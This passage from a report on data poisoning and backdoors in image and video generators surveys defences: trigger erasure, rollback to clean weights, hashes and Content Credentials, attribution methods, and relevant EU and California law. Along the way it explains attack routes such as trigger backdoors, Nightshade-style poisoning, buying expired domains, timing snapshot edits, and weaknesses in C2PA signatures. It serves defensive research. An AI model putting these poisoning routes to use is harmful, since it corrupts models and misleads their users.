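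Routine testing would mean running the same long list of ordinary prompts on every new version and counting what changes. The list should include words an attacker might choose, such as the names of professions, public figures and products. Reviewers should also look at many pictures together to spot repeated logos. Tools such as AutoDebias automate part of the search for biases. But new versions also differ for harmless reasons, so people would still have to investigate the changes.

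### Damage beyond the trigger

A backdoor can also harm a model's output for prompts that don't contain the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, used the Rickrolling attack to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw black-and-white pictures when a prompt contained a trigger. The attack also damaged the model's response to ordinary requests for that style, so it sometimes drew colour pictures for "a black and white photo of a cat".

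They measured how far each prompt's text vector had moved:

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1-\cos\bigl(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$ are the text encoder before and after the attack. A score of 0 means the vector still points the same way. The vectors for 120 prompts about black-and-white pictures moved, on average, 9.4 times as far as those for 120 prompts that used neutral words such as "photo". The ratio was 3.2 for an attack that used blurred pictures and 1.5 for one that used dogs.

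Chen and Zhu's explanation is that the attack trains the model to move triggered prompts towards the target while keeping the target itself in place, so much of the distortion falls on the target's neighbours. The match between pictures and prompts got significantly worse for related prompts in the black-and-white attack ($p<0.001$) but not in the dog attack ($p=0.83$). They point to larger losses among the worst 5% of dog prompts, but the difference is tiny (a CLIP score drop of 0.026, against 0.023 for unrelated prompts) and disappears among the worst 1%.

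Standard quality tests can miss this damage because few of their prompts involve the target. An earlier evaluation of Rickrolling found that the average CLIP score fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28. Developers who suspect a backdoor should also test the style or object it produces, although they may not know which style or object to test.

The effect on related prompts also depends on how the backdoor is planted. Changing only the vector of one invented word, and leaving the rest of the encoder alone, had little effect on related prompts. The researchers also trained a model on 100 Nightshade-style dirty-label samples, with "dog" as the attacked concept and "cat" as the substitute. Prompts about cats then produced worse pictures as well. But the text vectors moved in this experiment, so the training must have changed the text encoder. Stable Diffusion's developers keep the encoder fixed,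 so the result may not apply to a normal update of such a model.

### Erasing a trigger

To repair a backdoored model, Wang and colleagues first locate the trigger. They split a suspicious prompt in half, generate a picture from each half, and keep the half whose picture still resembles the one from the full prompt. They repeat this until one word or character is left. They then use a concept-editing method to change the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt.

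They tested two editing methods on 16 triggers they had already located, with 100 prompts for each. The similarity scores in the table, computed with CLIP, compare the repaired model's pictures with those from the same prompts without the trigger.

| Repair | Part of the model edited | Attack success | Similarity to normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97% | 0.52 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 20% | 0.53 |
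| ReFACT | Text encoder | 1% | 0.85 |

ReFACT worked well, with an average similarity of 0.90 for Rickrolling triggers and 0.80 for VillanDiffusion. UCE left three triggers fully active. For most of the others, it stopped the attacker's picture from appearing, but the new pictures didn't match the prompt either. Measuring only attack success would have made UCE look much better than it was.

Erasing can't remove a trigger that the detector missed, and it may not repair damaged outputs for prompts that don't contain the trigger. Chen and Zhu argue that making a trigger harmless hardly changes the vectors of these prompts, so a damaged black-and-white style would stay damaged. They didn't measure this, and the T2IShield test didn't cover such prompts.

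A service can also rewrite its users' prompts instead of changing the model. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that replacing words with synonyms does little against backdoors, but that longer, more detailed prompts weaken them. The service doesn't need to know the trigger, but rewriting may add details the user didn't want.

When the poisoned word is an ordinary one, erasing it or rewriting prompts doesn't help much, and the model has to learn the word again. If a model draws cats for "dog", erasing "dog" would leave it unable to draw dogs on request, and a rewritten prompt would still have to ask for a dog.

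### Going back to clean weights

If an attacker has changed only the text encoder, the owner may be able to replace it. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use a publicly released CLIP encoder, so restoring the original file should remove the trigger and the drift. Chen and Zhu suggest aligning a damaged encoder with a clean one, but anyone who has a clean copy of the same encoder can use that instead.

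Poison from web data usually ends up in the denoising network. When it does, the surest repair is to return to a version of the network saved before the poisoned data arrived. The developer must know roughly when that was, and loses everything the model has learned since. If the poison came in an update, the developer can remove the suspect pictures and repeat the update from the old version. If it was in the original training data, the developer has to train from scratch, which is far more expensive.

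Before retraining, a developer must also decide which pictures to remove. Tracing a bad output back to individual samples is difficult, but a developer who knows the attacked word may not need to. Both Nightshade and adversarial mislabelling produce samples whose captions name the attacked concept, so the developer could drop every picture captioned with that word or a related one and replace them with pictures from a trusted source. For most nouns, the dropped pictures would be less than 0.2% of the data. This wouldn't work for a logo that appears in pictures of all kinds of subjects. None of the studies described here has tested this repair.

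### Further training on clean data

Continuing to train the poisoned model takes less computation than retraining from scratch, but randomly chosen clean data repairs it slowly. Both Nightshade's effect and the biases planted by Naseh and colleagues persisted after such training, probably because very few of the clean images were related to the attacked words.

A developer who knows which word was poisoned can choose training pictures for it. Training on thousands of correctly captioned pictures of dogs should correct "dog" much faster, and including puppies, huskies and wolves should help with the related words that Nightshade also affects. The best evidence is indirect and comes from one example, in which Duan and colleagues weakened the poisoning of "joker" with clean preference training that used only joker prompts. The effect of such training on other subjects is unknown, and heavy training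 on one subject could make the model worse at others, so the developer would need to test unrelated prompts before releasing the repaired model.

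## Verifying where training data came from

A developer who suspects poisoning needs to know when each picture arrived and from whom. Provenance records can show that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, or that a particular person or camera signed it, but not that it was harmless to begin with. If an artist runs a drawing of a dog through Nightshade and posts it on a personal website, the file is poisoned even though its source is known and it never changes. Provenance checks therefore work much better against people who tamper with other people's data than against people who publish poisoned files of their own.

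### Checking that a picture hasn't changed

The usual defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. With a function such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel of an image changes the hash, and no one has publicly shown how to make a second file with the same hash.

When the makers of a dataset collect a picture, they compute its hash and publish the hash with the web address and caption. A user who later downloads the file at that address computes its hash and compares the two. If they match, the file is the one the makers collected; otherwise, the user discards it. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B would fill about 190 gigabytes, while the pictures take up several hundred terabytes.

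Published hashes protect a dataset only if the people downloading it check them. Two old collections of celebrity faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their study. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one compared the hashes with the files. After the researchers' warning, the makers of both Conceptual Captions datasets (CC-3M and CC-12M), LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made 75% of the requests to the domains they had bought.

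A hash also shows only that a file matches the version used to compute it. No one kept the original LAION-400M pictures, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had swapped a picture before that download, the poisoned file would match the hash.

The main drawback of checking hashes is lost data. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files from 2018 and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, though there is little reason to think many of the changes were malicious. Websites re-encode, crop and resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions. A developer who turned on the check would lose 62% of the pictures that still load, which is a strong reason to leave it off. The loss should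 be smaller for a newer dataset, since the CC-3M files had five years to change.

A perceptual hash is a possible compromise because it stays nearly the same when a picture is shrunk or compressed, but attackers can construct a different picture with almost the same hash. Clean-label poison may not need such a construction. Someone who bought a dog breeder's old domain could put the breeder's own photographs back online with a perturbation added. The photographs would look the same as before, and perceptual hashes are designed to ignore such small differences.

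Hashes are much more practical for pictures that a developer has stored, because the developer controls the files and has no reason to expect harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker might break into a dataset maker's account and give some users a different list of addresses, captions and hashes. They suggest a public log, like the one that records website certificates, so that all users can confirm they have the same list.

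### Making snapshots harder to time

If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker who wanted to frontrun a snapshot wouldn't know when to make an edit. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism on the English Wikipedia, so the chance that an article's turn comes while a bad edit is online would be about

$$\frac{\Delta}{t_n - t_0} = \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 10\%$$

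where $\Delta$ is the average time to a reversion and $t_n - t_0$ is the length of the copying process. Carlini and colleagues accordingly estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles. Their 6.5% estimate for today's snapshots is deliberately low, so a fairer comparison is with the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, since an attacker can currently time an edit to within about an hour. By that rough standard, random order would cut the success rate by about two thirds.

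Waiting before publication helps more. Wikipedia could copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Volunteers catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a fifth as many would remain after a day as after five minutes.

Both defences are weaker for articles that few people watch and for Wikipedias with few moderators. An attacker with many accounts could also keep restoring an edit. Neither defence works against a change that moderators can't recognise as harmful, such as a perturbed picture. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it changed its process.

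Common Crawl has no moderators, so waiting for corrections would not help. For data like this, the researchers suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. This would exclude a poisoned picture posted only on one artist's page, but also most original photographs and drawings, which often appear in only one place. An attacker could also get around the rule by posting the same pair on enough cheap domains.

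### What Content Credentials sign

A hash in a dataset's list can only show whether a file has changed since someone compiled the list, while Content Credentials can trace an image back to the moment a camera took it. Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard (C2PA, 2026) uses a photograph as an example. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, which might include the camera model, the location and a small preview. One assertion contains a hash of the picture. The camera then lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim with a private key, and stores everything in the image file as a manifest. Editing software can add its own manifest, which refers to the earlier one. To check the file, a program recomputes the hash,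 verifies the signature, and looks up whether the issuer of the signer's certificate is on a trusted list.

The hash is called a hard binding because it no longer matches if any of the bytes it covers change. The standard also allows soft bindings, such as an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's content, which software can use to find the manifest in a database after someone has removed it from the file.

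C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is good or bad. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), also stresses that valid credentials don't prove that content is true. How far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* adds that credentials don't show what happened before the first signature. An artist could therefore apply Nightshade to a drawing and then sign it, and the credentials would be valid.

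Soft bindings have the same weakness as perceptual hashes. A watermark has to survive small changes, so it could also survive a poisoning perturbation, and the poisoned copy would still lead to the original's manifest. The copy would not match the hash in that manifest, but ordinary recompression also causes a mismatch, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that a picture was poisoned.

The signatures can be unreliable. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and concluded that it fails to meet its own security goals. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature, while another approved tool rejected it. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates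 optional.

Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, because the phone leaves that part of the file out of the hash. They could also replace timestamps without being detected. These faults could help an attacker fake a picture's origin, but they don't let the attacker change pixels that the hash covers.

Credentials can also stop validating over time. According to C2PA, a signature that has a trusted timestamp can be checked indefinitely. But Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from an Arizona government pilot project that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. A developer who keeps images for years would do better to check their credentials when collecting them and store the results.

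### Whether credentials reach a training set

Many files have credentials from the moment they are created. Leica sold the first consumer camera that adds them to photos in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, found them in newly generated files from Grok, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, ChatGPT and Runway.

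Few of these credentials survive publication. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading remove them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large social platforms, and all eight removed its credentials, according to a copy of its story in the AI Incident Database. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its credentials when saved with the site's download button, but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". A crawler that fetches files from their addresses may well get the version without credentials.

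No one seems to have measured what share of a web-scale training set has valid credentials. The nearest figure is for copyright metadata, which is a different kind of metadata. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2018 study by the company Imatag that found copyright metadata in only 3% of images on the internet.

Software can also fail to recognise provenance data that survives. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's. It describes a test from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, in which the best platforms labelled 67% of synthetic posts and Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Platforms can fail to label posts even when the metadata is intact, but these results show that a developer can't assume standard software will find every credential.

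A developer who accepted only pictures with credentials would lose nearly all of the web's pictures, but accepting unsigned pictures as well would let attackers avoid the check by not signing theirs. No laboratory appears to have published an account of selecting training pictures by their credentials. A more realistic use is to exclude pictures whose credentials label them as AI-generated. That could slow the spread of a planted logo from one model's output into another model's training data, although it would miss every picture whose credentials someone had removed.

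Young and colleagues recommend combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark that links back to that metadata, and storing cameras' signing keys in secure hardware. They don't expect high-confidence results from ordinary offline cameras without it. These measures would make it easier to establish where a picture came from, but they wouldn't show whether its maker had poisoned it.

### Known sources, licences and records

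Developers can also choose which sources to get pictures from. A website's reputation is a poor guide by itself, because anyone who buys an expired domain inherits its reputation. Criminals have long bought old banking domains for this reason. A developer could at least check whether a domain has changed hands since the dataset's makers visited it, and drop its pictures if it has.

Licensed pictures are harder to poison anonymously. A museum or news agency knows who made most of its pictures, and a contract can require it to report problems. A stock library that accepts uploads from thousands of contributors offers less protection, since any of them could submit poisoned pictures. But the library could trace those pictures to an account and remove everything else uploaded from it. The developer still needs to filter licensed pictures, because a licence doesn't guarantee that they are free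 of poison.

Good records help developers trace poisoned data, whatever its source. For each picture, a developer could store the web address, the time of collection, the hash, every caption and its captioner, and the training runs that used the picture. If a model then started drawing cats when asked for dogs, the developer could look for dog captions that came from a few domains or arrived in the same week. Without the dates, the developer would struggle to tell which saved version of the model was still clean.

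*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA and five other security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a similar record that is signed and lets people add entries but not change old ones. When a developer permanently crops or resizes a picture, the new version gets its own entry. If the database fails its signature check before a training run, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the data. These measures protect against dishonest employees and intruders, whom the checks on web addresses would not stop.

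### Tracing an output back to training pictures

Training data attribution estimates which training samples produced a suspicious output. One direct test is to remove a picture, retrain the model, and see whether the output changes. Doing this for each of a million pictures would take a million training runs, so researchers use approximations.

Many methods compare gradients. If training on a certain picture pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the suspicious output would, that picture probably made the output more likely. A common form of the estimate is

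$$I(x_i,\hat{x}) \approx g(\hat{x})^{T}\, C^{-1}\, g(x_i)$$

Here $g(x_i)$ is the gradient for the training picture, $g(\hat{x})$ is the gradient for the output, and $C$ describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for directions in which a small change in the weights has a large effect. If a model has a billion weights, each gradient contains a billion numbers. At two bytes per number, the gradients of a million pictures would fill 2 petabytes, so researchers compress them or avoid storing them.

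The theory behind these estimates assumes a much simpler loss than real generators use. Zheng, Pang and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) that estimates without a theoretical justification far outperformed the justified ones. Early tests were also small. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) used sets of 5,000 to 50,000 pictures, and *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), which attributes each denoising step separately, used two academic datasets.

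Other methods rely on unlearning, a short extra round of training that makes a model forget something. For example, an investigator can make a copy of the model forget the suspicious output, then look for training pictures that the copy handles worse than before. This is slow because each output needs its own round. To avoid this delay, *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of such a method to train a search system that finds influential pictures in a few seconds. The paper tests the system on Stable Diffusion models and LAION data, and reports that it is 2,500 to 400,000 times faster than existing methods.

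Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) similarly sped up a gradient method by training a small network to reproduce its rankings from the generator's internal activity (*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*). Their approach also covers flow matching. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods aren't reliable or robust enough for real use, and propose an unlearning method to improve on them (*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*).

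An outsider without access to the model can only compare its outputs with the training pictures. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) does this by matching small patches of each. Nightshade would probably mislead this method. If a poisoned model draws a cat when prompted for a dog, the patches will match real photographs of cats instead of the poisoned pictures, which look like dogs.

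*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) introduces Motive, a gradient method that separates a training clip's influence on movement from its influence on appearance. Fine-tuning on the 10% of clips selected with Motive produced motion at least as good as fine-tuning on the whole dataset. A method like this might find clips that caused a model to make cyclists vanish, but finding a few deliberately disguised clips is harder than choosing useful ones.

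### Attribution decay

A study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford at MIT raises the more basic problem that an output may have no single source. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how they avoided both approximations and retraining by building generators out of many small parts, each trained on a different portion of the data. To see what a generator would have produced without a certain picture, they switched off every part trained on it.

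For an output $\hat{x}$, let $\hat{x}_{-i}$ be what the generator draws without item $i$. The researchers measured

$$r(\hat{x}) = \max_i\; d(\hat{x},\hat{x}_{-i})$$

where $d$ is the distance between two pictures. This "counterfactual radius" is the largest change that removing any one item can cause. They trained 24 of these generators on 256 to more than 160,000 pictures from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the datasets grew, following an inverse power law. The researchers call this attribution decay.

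The method itself could have caused the decay, since a generator with many parts may depend less on each one. Dai and Gifford therefore also trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets and saw the same decay. It persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data, and with four measures of similarity. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a test with public-domain works by 744 artists, in which the researchers left out one artist at a time.

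Their largest dataset was still thousands of times smaller than those of commercial generators. Applying the result to commercial generators is therefore an extrapolation, though the trend suggests that individual pictures matter even less in them. This would also explain why attribution methods could be fast and still give disappointing results, since a search system always returns a list of the most influential pictures, even if removing the first one would change nothing.

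Poisoning can still work in large datasets despite attribution decay. Suppose 100 Nightshade samples make a model draw cats for "dog". The other 99 would have nearly the same effect if one were removed, so removing samples one at a time would make each seem unimportant. Removing all 100 would make the model draw dogs again. Poison samples are unusual because they work together, whereas Dai and Gifford studied ordinary collections.

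Attribution to groups is therefore more promising for investigating an attack. *GUDA*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML, estimates the effect of leaving out a whole group of training pictures by briefly training the finished model further instead of retraining it from scratch. The investigator has to guess the group first, and records of domains and dates would help with that. Removing one website's poisoned pictures could still leave copies that other people had posted. Yavuz makes a similar point about art: a dataset without a famous painting may still contain parodies and glimpses of it.

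Dai and Gifford's design might also make repairs easier. If a developer trained each part of a generator on different websites, they could switch off one part to remove everything the generator learned from a suspicious website, without retraining. An attacker could get around this by spreading poisoned samples over many websites. No one appears to have tested the design against poisoning.

### What official guidance and law require

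The NSA's *AI Data Security* contains the most specific official advice on the attacks described here. Its guidance is non-binding and meant for organisations that use AI, especially government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. For datasets shared as lists of web addresses, it recommends that makers publish hashes and revisit the pictures regularly, and that users discard any file that fails the hash check. For sites such as Wikipedia, it recommends random or delayed snapshots. It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

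The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains nothing "known" to be compromised. A supplier could honestly sign such a statement without having checked for poisoned data. The agencies admit that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, and they call the task a "best-effort endeavor".

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses data poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, which must have measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate their training data. High-risk systems include those that employers use for hiring and some that police use, but usually not ordinary image generators. The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

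The Act's disclosure rule, in Article 53, covers more image and video generators. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, text-to-image and text-to-video models count as general-purpose if their training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The Commission's template for the summary includes the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped domains.

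California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, but they don't have to check the data for poisoning. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developers bought or licensed the data, when they collected it, and how they cleaned it.

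Summaries like these could show whether a company used LAION, which outsiders often can't tell today. They don't include a hash or URL for each picture, so outsiders couldn't use them to find a poisoned sample. The EU's list of domains might help an attacker a little, by showing which websites a developer collects the most data from.
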